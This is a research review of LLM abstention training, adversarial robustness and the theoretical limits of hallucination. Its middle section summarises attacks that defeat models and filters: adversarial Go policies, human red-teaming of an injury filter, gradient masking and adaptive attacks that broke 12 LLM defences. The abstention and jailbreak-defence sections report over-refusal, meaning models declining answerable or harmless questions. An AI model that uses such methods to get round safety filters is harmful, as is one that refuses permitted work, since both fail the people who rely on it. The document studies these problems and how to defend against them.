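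The researchers also investigated the cause. Training on unknown facts might teach a model to make up answers, or the new facts might overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model had simply learned to make up answers, the damage should have been similar in both cases, so overwriting is the better explanation here. But the test covered only facts the model already knew, so it can't show whether the model also made up more answers about facts it had never known.

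If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its new drug protocols and stops training early, the model will have learned few of them. If training continues, the model may get older facts wrong, and because drug names often resemble one another, these errors could be worse. This is a reason for the hospital to supply the protocols by retrieval and use fine-tuning for behaviour.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that developers should add facts during continued pretraining, before fine-tuning, because models resist new facts afterwards. They say that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its ignorance. Their method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on one set of factual questions from 16.3% to 48.6%. The model was still wrong or had no answer on just over half of the questions, so it would still need to recognise which ones it could not answer correctly.

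### Reinforcement learning can discourage abstention

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. If every problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for saying "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before this training and 8% afterwards.

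The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution, and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. After this training, the model declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in the test. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after the usual training.

The training also seemed to carry over to another field. The model went from declining 9% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live, to declining 99%. However, Shi and colleagues didn't include any answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100%.

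*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions, more than 35,000 of them unanswerable. One asks how much prednisone a dog needs at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This happened even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

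Developers published another family of models with a copy from each stage of training. Training on example answers and preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made it worse. The reasoning models' working often expressed doubt before a definite final answer. The decline is therefore more likely due to the type of reward than to an inability to detect that something is missing.

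These models are old, and newer ones don't all follow the pattern. Fan and colleagues gave models a short-answer test of invented and obscure items. GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often with reasoning switched on, especially for real but obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. So reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. The difference may come from what each developer rewarded, though this test can't confirm that.

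Many of these questions are also impossible for anyone to answer. A model can learn to spot a missing weight or a false premise without learning which facts it can recall, so improving the first skill doesn't guarantee improving the second.

### More caution or better judgement?

A model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. In this invented example, a model is given 1,000 questions and has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right on each. The chance is 95% for 400 questions, 80% for 200, 60% for another 200 and 20% for the remaining 200.

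| Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| 50% | 800 | 660 | 140 | 17.5% |
| 75% | 600 | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| 90% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% removes 40 errors but also 160 right answers. The model answers fewer questions, but it has learned nothing about its own knowledge.

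Suppose a second model also gets 700 right when it answers everything, but its confidence is 98% on 600 questions and 28% on the rest. If it answers only those 600, it gets 12 wrong, while the first model gets 60 wrong when it answers the same number. Comparing models at equal coverage shows which one's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models already fine-tuned to abstain and found that the training mostly made them more cautious. Trust-Align 3B correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from. But it also over-refused, meaning it declined questions it could have answered. It attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the original model correctly answered 43.2% of those Trust-Align declined.

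The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because its developers trained it to decline whenever the retrieved documents lacked the answer, while the test also accepted answers from memory. Still, the comparison shows how a fixed rule about documents that works in one setting can lose right answers in another.

### Training against a confidence filter

If training gives a model better judgement, it should beat the simpler method of leaving the model unchanged and hiding any answer whose estimated confidence is too low. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B. For the filter, they asked the original model whether its own answer was true, then used 500 marked answers to convert its response into a probability. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model, called a selector, to judge answers.

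A right answer scored 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, where *t* is the required confidence. This sets the same threshold as the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed. The table shows the average score across thresholds of 65% and 85%. A model that declines every question scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those | TriviaQA: score per 100 | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, of those | NQ-Open: score per 100 |
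|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Fine-tuned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and was wrong less often, so it judged answers better. Training the model to decide for itself worked less well, but each of those runs used only 504 questions, and the results varied a lot between runs. Reinforcement learning with more data might do better.

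All the training used TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, every method scored below 0, so a user would have done better with a model that never answered. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time there, compared with 65% for the original model. But its confidence was poorly calibrated, and the cut-off from TriviaQA did not suit NQ-Open.

Kalai and colleagues hope that a model can adjust to whatever threshold its instructions state, but so far this works poorly. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only about 2 percentage points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a single model responded weakly to the stated penalty. In that earlier study, however, models that were each trained for a single penalty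 did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high.

Adjusting the training reward doesn't always give fine control either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the reward for declining, while a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Raising the reward for declining from −1 to −0.9 should make a model decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Instead, the share of questions answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further to 0, which implies a 50% threshold, made little consistent difference. The multiple-choice results from Jha and colleagues matched the thresholds implied by the rewards much more closely, perhaps because the chance of being right is easier to estimate when guessing among four options.

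### How a model decides whether to answer

Several studies have looked inside models to find out why they attempt questions they get wrong. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. The higher-scoring token matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

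A model's score for each token is the sum of contributions from many components across its layers, so the researchers could measure how far each component shifted the model towards answering or declining. Typically, about 5% of the components mattered most. Of these, the ones in earlier layers shifted the model towards answering, and the ones in later layers shifted it back towards declining, often not far enough. On average, the total still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions.

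Strengthening the components that pushed the model towards declining hardly reduced these wrong attempts, even when the researchers multiplied the components' output by 1,000. But a small separate network that read the activity of all the important components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own score, and it declined answerable questions less than half as often. The model evidently contained useful information that it did not use. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models.

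This supports the claim that fine-tuning has something to work with. But a general reluctance to answer can look like self-knowledge. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that made models decline to answer when the researchers added it. Adding it raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on three sets of questions where declining was appropriate, but also raised it from at most 14% to between 64% and 90% on small talk. One model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context.

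### Errors in the grading

Training can cause over-refusal if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader rejects a fifth of right answers because of their wording. A model that is right 60% of the time will then be marked right only 48% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model gets a higher average reward by declining than by answering.

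Terven and colleagues marked answers by matching them to a list of accepted wordings. They reviewed 150 responses and found 40 that the matching had wrongly marked as errors. They sampled separately from different groups of responses, so these counts don't show how often the matching was wrong on the full tests. They also considered using a language model as the judge, but it agreed with the expected verdict on only 44 of 56 test cases.

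Pan and colleagues used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to assign rewards during training and to grade the final test. Kirichenko and colleagues had found it 88% accurate at recognising abstentions. If the model misclassifies vague wrong answers as abstentions, training will encourage such answers, and they will be scored as an improvement on the test. A different grader for the test, preferably a person, would be more likely to catch this.

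### Does abstention carry over to other fields?

In several recent results that favor fine-tuning, abstention carried over to questions unlike those used in training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to estimate their confidence after answering mathematics problems, all of which had answers. The ability carried over to other fields and to unanswerable questions, which the models can't have learned to decline out of habit because this training included none. In one test, accepting only answers above 75% confidence kept over 80% of all answers, and the accuracy of those kept was 10 points higher than the accuracy of the full set.

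*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also trained a model on mathematics, and found hints that its abstention carried over to the history, medicine and geography questions in AbstentionBench. *Abstain-R1* (2026) improved abstention in most of eight fields while keeping accuracy about the same, although *DeclineCraft* found that the trained model was about 4 points less accurate than the original on *DeclineCraft*'s questions. Gemini 4 Argon has a low hallucination rate across the 42 topics of AA-Omniscience, so its habit of abstaining, at least, is also unlikely to be limited to a very narrow range of subjects.

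Other attempts have been less successful. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions about time and found that abstention was hard to transfer to other subjects, and that reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model made the right choice on 72.6% of questions in a new dataset after training on one set, and on 68.2% after training on another. Without this additional training, the same model got 70.2% when its prompt offered the option to abstain.

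In that study, the model's ability to rank questions by whether they were answerable carried over well, and most of the loss came from the answers themselves and the rule for when to decline. Terven and colleagues found something similar on NQ-Open. Training may well improve a model's general ability to tell which questions it can answer, but the cut-off for declining has to be set again for each field. A hospital could set one using a few hundred marked questions of its own, but it couldn't rely on a cut-off set on trivia.

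A better experiment would train a model to abstain in one field, such as medicine, and test it in another, such as law. The test would ask identically worded questions about famous and obscure cases, so that the wording gave no clue about whether to decline. The researchers would compare the trained model with the original model with a confidence filter added, adjust both to answer the same share of questions, such as 60%, and have lawyers mark the answers.

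If the trained model made clearly fewer errors than the filtered model at every level of coverage, it would have learned something about its own knowledge. If they made about the same number, training would have added only caution, which a developer can get more easily by raising the filter's threshold. The test would be most useful on a leading model, because most public experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

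## Does robustness to known attacks extend to new ones?

Adversarial training fixes the kinds of failure its search finds. Critics argue that systems in high-stakes use will also fail in other ways, because attackers invent new methods and ordinary users do things developers didn't plan for. Advocates reply that training on enough different attacks should make a model more robust in general, much as a doctor who has seen many unusual cases copes better with a new one.

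### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that read a paragraph and answer a question about it. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. In one example, a program had to name the quarterback who was 38 when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph named John Elway, and the added sentence mentioned a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The program answered correctly before the sentence was added and chose Jeff Dean afterward.

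Across 16 published programs, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because of ordinary slips unrelated to the added sentences. Jia and Liang then retrained one of the programs on a mix of ordinary paragraphs and paragraphs with an added sentence.

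| Test paragraphs | Score after ordinary training | Score after training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Sentences built as in training | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentences built differently | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The sentences in the last row differed only in that they came at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and contained a different set of wrong answers. The program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the wrong answers it had seen in training. A developer who tested it only on the second row would have thought the problem nearly solved.

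Jia and Liang produced their sentences once, before the retraining, so the program was never trained on new ones aimed at its current weaknesses. Full adversarial training might have worked better, but *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) applied a gradient-based version to later reading programs and found that it raised ordinary scores but did little to protect against Jia and Liang's sentences. Developers who train today's models on misleading passages should therefore test them on passages built differently.

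### Other ways to alter a picture

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4 on a 0–255 scale. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker could also choose larger changes concentrated in fewer pixels, accuracy fell to 16.4%. When the attacker could choose either the original attack or a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%.

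Some robustness did carry over to a new kind of attack. A classifier trained only against concentrated changes got 53.4% of pictures right when an attacker spread small changes over every pixel, whereas an ordinary classifier got none right.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained classifiers on two kinds of change at once, using whichever was more damaging for each picture. This raised accuracy to 61.1% when the attacker could choose between spread-out and concentrated changes. Classifiers trained on only one of these kinds scored 71.0% and 66.2% against that kind, so a single classifier that matched both could have reached 66.2% at most. The same method gave 65.7% against pixel changes and rotations, but accuracy dropped to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes in the same picture. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number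 of kinds of change, and a developer has to think of each kind first.

Advocates have a better example in more recent work. Malik and colleagues found that their robust models produced much less toxic text when attackers altered pictures to provoke it, although the models had not been trained against such attacks. The attackers had a new goal, but they were still making small changes to pixels.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

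Even a defence that worked against every attack might make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used a simple made-up task to prove that this can happen.

Suppose a classifier has to predict whether an input's label is +1 or −1. Each input contains one strong clue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 if the label is +1 or −0.03 if it is −1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average to predict the label is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

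If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06, they can shift the average of the weak clues from around 0.03 to around −0.03, which makes the classifier that uses them wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong clue is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the high accuracy of the first with the robustness of the second, because it can't tell an attack from an ordinary input on which the clues disagree. Under attack, the strong clue is usually right and the weak ones are wrong. On about 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong clue is wrong and the weak ones are right.

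To be right on 99% of ordinary inputs, it can mistakenly follow the strong clue in at most a fifth of those disagreements. Its accuracy under attack is then at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. If 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs is enough, it can follow the strong clue in up to four-fifths of the disagreements, and the limit rises to 76%. More training data can't raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

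Real pictures may differ from this task. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the task doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because the altered input really is more likely to belong to the other class. A slightly altered picture of a horse still shows a horse. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, in standard image sets, pictures from different categories are almost never close enough for a small change to turn one into the other. It concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

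Tsipras and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy in practice. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy when they used the full training sets, but it could raise accuracy when they used little training data, especially on handwritten digits.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk since then. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was nearly 8 percentage points below that of ordinary training in 2017, but the current top model on RobustBench is only about 1 point below the same baseline. The gap is probably a little larger than that, because ordinary training on as much data would probably also score higher. Still, the comparison supports the reply that more data and larger models reduce the trade-off, and Malik and colleagues report that large-scale adversarial pretraining also helps.

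### Training for too long

Robustness can also fail to extend to new pictures when the attack stays the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust error, the share of test pictures the network gets wrong under attack. Robust error fell to a low of 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the network kept improving on attacked versions of its training pictures. On ImageNet, robust error rose from 62.7% to an average of 85.5%.

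In robust overfitting, the network increasingly learns to handle attacks on particular training pictures, which doesn't help it with attacks on others. Large networks seldom have this problem in ordinary training, so developers usually train them for as long as they can.

The simplest remedy is to use the version of the network saved before its robustness declined. With this change, the original PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES and other later methods may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

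Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, but only extra unlabelled pictures improved on early stopping, and those results varied widely during training. More data is a natural remedy because a network can't memorise 300 million pictures as easily as 50,000, but the extra data only makes the network better at resisting the attack it trained on.

### A superhuman Go program

The most thorough test of new attacks comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. Go should be a good setting for robustness because the best programs are far stronger than any person, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program can resist attacks without getting worse at ordinary play.

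Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough search to beat the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

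Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluates large ring-shaped groups of its own stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, then lost the group and the game. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help.

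In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker's win rate then fell to zero over 50 games. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first defence, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. For the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design had caused the blind spot.

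| Defended program | New attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Earlier attacker with more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attacker with a different strategy | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Earlier attacker with more training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
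| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Earlier attacker with more training | 65,536 | 78% |

With less search, the defended programs lost more often, up to 92% of games for KataGo's official version and 90% for the nine-round version.

All but one of the attackers in the table exploited the same weakness with ring-shaped groups. They varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person. Amateurs can learn the general idea and explain it to beginners. Even after many examples, the programs seem to have learned to handle only particular shapes, much as Jia and Liang's reading program learned to ignore the last sentence. The new type of network didn't help either, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training a program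 mainly against itself.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against the nine-round version at 4,096 positions per move, and further training didn't improve that result. Training against any fixed attack also took little computation. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a way to find varied attacks with less computation might make a Go program fully robust.

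The Go results are probably a better guide to language models than the CIFAR-10 results are. An attacker who chooses every move in a long game has much more freedom than one who can change each pixel only slightly, and a chatbot user, who can type anything, has similar freedom. However, Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### People searching for failures

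Software can determine who won a game of Go, but in many critical uses people have to judge whether an output is a failure, so each adversarial example takes a lot of human work. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial training under these conditions in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Its system had to continue a short story without injuring any of the characters, with an injury standing in for a catastrophe. One language model wrote the next sentence, and another, the filter, blocked it if it seemed to describe an injury.

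The researchers trained the filter on 166,210 labelled examples, then replaced some of these with examples that had fooled it. People wrote the first batch of replacements by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased that batch to make a second, and people produced a third with software that helped them rewrite sentences. The researchers set the filter so strictly that it blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Since the story model could try again after a sentence was blocked, readers still rated the finished stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

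On ordinary story continuations, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, or about 0.08%, both before and after adversarial training, so this test showed no benefit. But after the training, people needed about twice as long to find a failure: 44 minutes instead of 20 by hand, and 26 instead of 13 with the software. The failures they found were also milder, and more often implied an injury than described one.

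This is a real improvement, but it is still far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require, because a paid worker could find a failure in less than half an hour. The attackers also used the same methods that had produced much of the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about new kinds of attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against old attacks usually makes it look better than it is. The original Go attacker won none of its 50 games against the improved KataGo, and a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the problem was solved. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, then designs an attack for it.

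A defence can also hide failures from attacks without removing them, through what researchers call gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the loss is flat around a picture and then jumps, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even though a small change to the picture would still fool the network.

Tramèr and Boneh found that adversarial training itself can hide the gradient that some attacks rely on. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits despite three kinds of change to the image. It appeared to resist all three under gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't need a gradient. The network had learned to ignore marks fainter than a threshold, which protected it against small changes to every pixel but hid the gradient for the other two kinds of change.

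*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed for them defeated six completely and one partly. The training method of Mądry and colleagues was not among the seven, which helps explain why its measured robustness has dropped so little since 2017.

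The same problem has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the testers knew how the defence worked and had the time and computing power to adapt their attacks. Malik and colleagues found random image transformations very effective, but the attackers didn't know about them, so the defence hasn't yet passed such a test.

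### Covering more of the language

Language models with adversarial training can resist elaborate attacks but still comply with a harmful request when someone simply rewords or translates it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because the training data covers too little of what people might write. Continuous adversarial training searches for the worst change near each training request, but those requests come from a small, fixed set. A reworded request can lie far from all of them, so a better search around each one won't find it.

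Their method, distributional adversarial training, expands the set before the search begins. They used a language model to generate 1,000 requests for each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and kept the 16 most effective of each kind. They applied CAT, the continuous method, to these 1,600 requests. If the generated requests closely match what people would write, a low worst-case loss on them implies a low worst-case loss in use. Hu and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between these two losses. The limit shrinks as the match improves, but nobody can measure the match for all possible requests.

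They tested the models on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on a mixture of attacks.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 100% |
| CAT | 88% | 93% |
| MixAT | 77% | 75% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 36% | 18% |

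The new method cut the attack success rate by more than half compared with MixAT, the best earlier method. But nearly all of that gain came from the strongest of the five attacks, which generated its requests in the same way as the new training data. Against each of the other four, both methods held the success rate to 8% or less, and neither was clearly better. The main tests also left out the rewordings and translations that motivated the work.

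Wider coverage helped within these limits. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated requests per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. The test requests came from a different collection than the training requests, so the model hadn't just memorised the subjects.

The method also made models refuse more harmless requests. A hospital, for example, could hardly use a model that refused many ordinary questions about overdoses. On a test of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, the share answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. CAT and MixAT had almost the same effect on Llama-3-8B, so the problem is not unique to the new method.

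### Holding back whole families of attack

To find out whether robustness extends to new attacks, researchers could sort known attacks on language models into perhaps ten families that work in different ways. They would train copies of one model against one, three, six or nine families, then test every copy on a family that none of them had trained on. The attackers would know each copy's defence and use the same amount of computing power against each, and every copy would have to answer the same share of harmless requests. The researchers would repeat the experiment with a different family held back each time.

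If the success rate of attacks from the unseen family fell steadily towards zero as the number of training families grew, that would be good evidence that adversarial training teaches something general. If the rate levelled off at, say, 30%, training on more attacks of known kinds would not make the model safe for critical use.

The amount of computation an attack requires also matters. Several of the Go attackers needed about 5% to 26% of the computation used to train the program they beat. A defence that raised this to a hundred times the program's training computation would stop most attackers. But only one attacker has to do that computation, since others can copy a successful attack, as the expert who beat KataGo by hand did.

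Accidental failures need a separate test because no attacker chooses them. A hospital could record every serious failure in a system's first year of use and have people who hadn't built the system check which ones resembled examples from its adversarial training. If most did, the developers would have searched in the right places but would need to train the system more thoroughly on what they found. If few did, more training on the same kinds of example would not fix most of the failures.

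## Is some hallucination unavoidable in principle?

None of the remedies removes every error, and some researchers argue that no remedy ever could. They cite mathematical proofs, but discussions of these proofs often run together three different claims:

- Base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining, will state some falsehoods.
- Every model gets some questions wrong.
- No system in use can avoid hallucinating.

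Researchers have proved versions of the claims about base models and about every model, under certain assumptions. Neither proof establishes the claim about systems in use. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that every model fails on at least one question, but treats this as proof of the claim about systems in use, concluding that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

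### Why base models make errors

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied facts that follow no pattern. One of their examples is a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should treat such sentences as likely, because people write them. But if it makes up new ones, nearly all will be false.

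Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general result by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and judging whether a statement is valid. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can also act as a judge that accepts statements above some threshold and rejects the rest. If it judges badly, it must also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

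- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- The misjudgement rate is how often the model is wrong on a test of validity. Half of the test consists of valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half consists of random picks from all plausible errors.
- |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible errors. The judge's threshold is a probability of 1/|*E*|.
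- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the source text that those statements make up.

One example is a question about the birthday of a man whose date never appeared in the training text, where the source would always give the date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so when the model is used as a judge, it rejects every date. It is right to reject the wrong dates but wrong to reject the correct one, which makes up half the test, so its misjudgement rate is 50%. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The error rate must then be at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365,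 or 99.7%.

The factor of two comes from the two ways a judge can be wrong. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. A calibrated model gives the statements at or below this threshold the same total probability as the source does. The few valid ones account for little of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

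### Facts that appear once

The same approach gives an error rate for a whole class of facts. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A base model asked about birthdays in the same proportions would have to guess about 20% of the time, and almost every guess would be wrong, so it should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong.

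The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some terms from this figure:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, and *N* is the number of examples. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and no miscalibration, the bound is about 18.9%. With a million examples it drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is below zero, so it doesn't constrain the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to *s*, so this cause alone need not push the rate much above *s*.

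Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries. Every capital appears many times in the training data, so *s* is zero and the bound does not imply any errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, yet models have often invented them. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem therefore does not rule out fixing invented references through better engineering.

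### How a model can escape the bound

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one standard wording, and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Relaxing the first two assumptions would probably raise the error rate. But if people ask mostly about celebrities, the rate could be well below 20%.

The most important assumption is calibration, which here means only that the model's probabilities match those of the source text, not that its stated confidence is accurate. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero because, if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce its training loss.

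Later training has no such effect. A model that always answers "I don't know" to the birthday question still has a misjudgement rate of 50%, because it gives the right date no probability. But it gives all its probability to an answer that the source never uses, so δ is 1. The lower bound on its error rate becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero and so allows the model's actual error rate of zero. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as meaning that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues write that well-trained assistants "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense. A model can lose this kind of calibration and still report its confidence accurately to users.

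Poor calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, since a model can be both miscalibrated and wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked what a model has to give up to avoid hallucinating altogether. They use Kalai and Vempala's setting, in which every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If at most one in 365 of those statements can be true, then on average at least 364/365 of the probability that a model gives to new statements goes to false ones. Spreading the probability widely doesn't help, because most of the statements are false, and neither does putting it all on one statement, which has at most a 1 in 365 chance of being true. A model can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it never goes beyond the statements in its training data.

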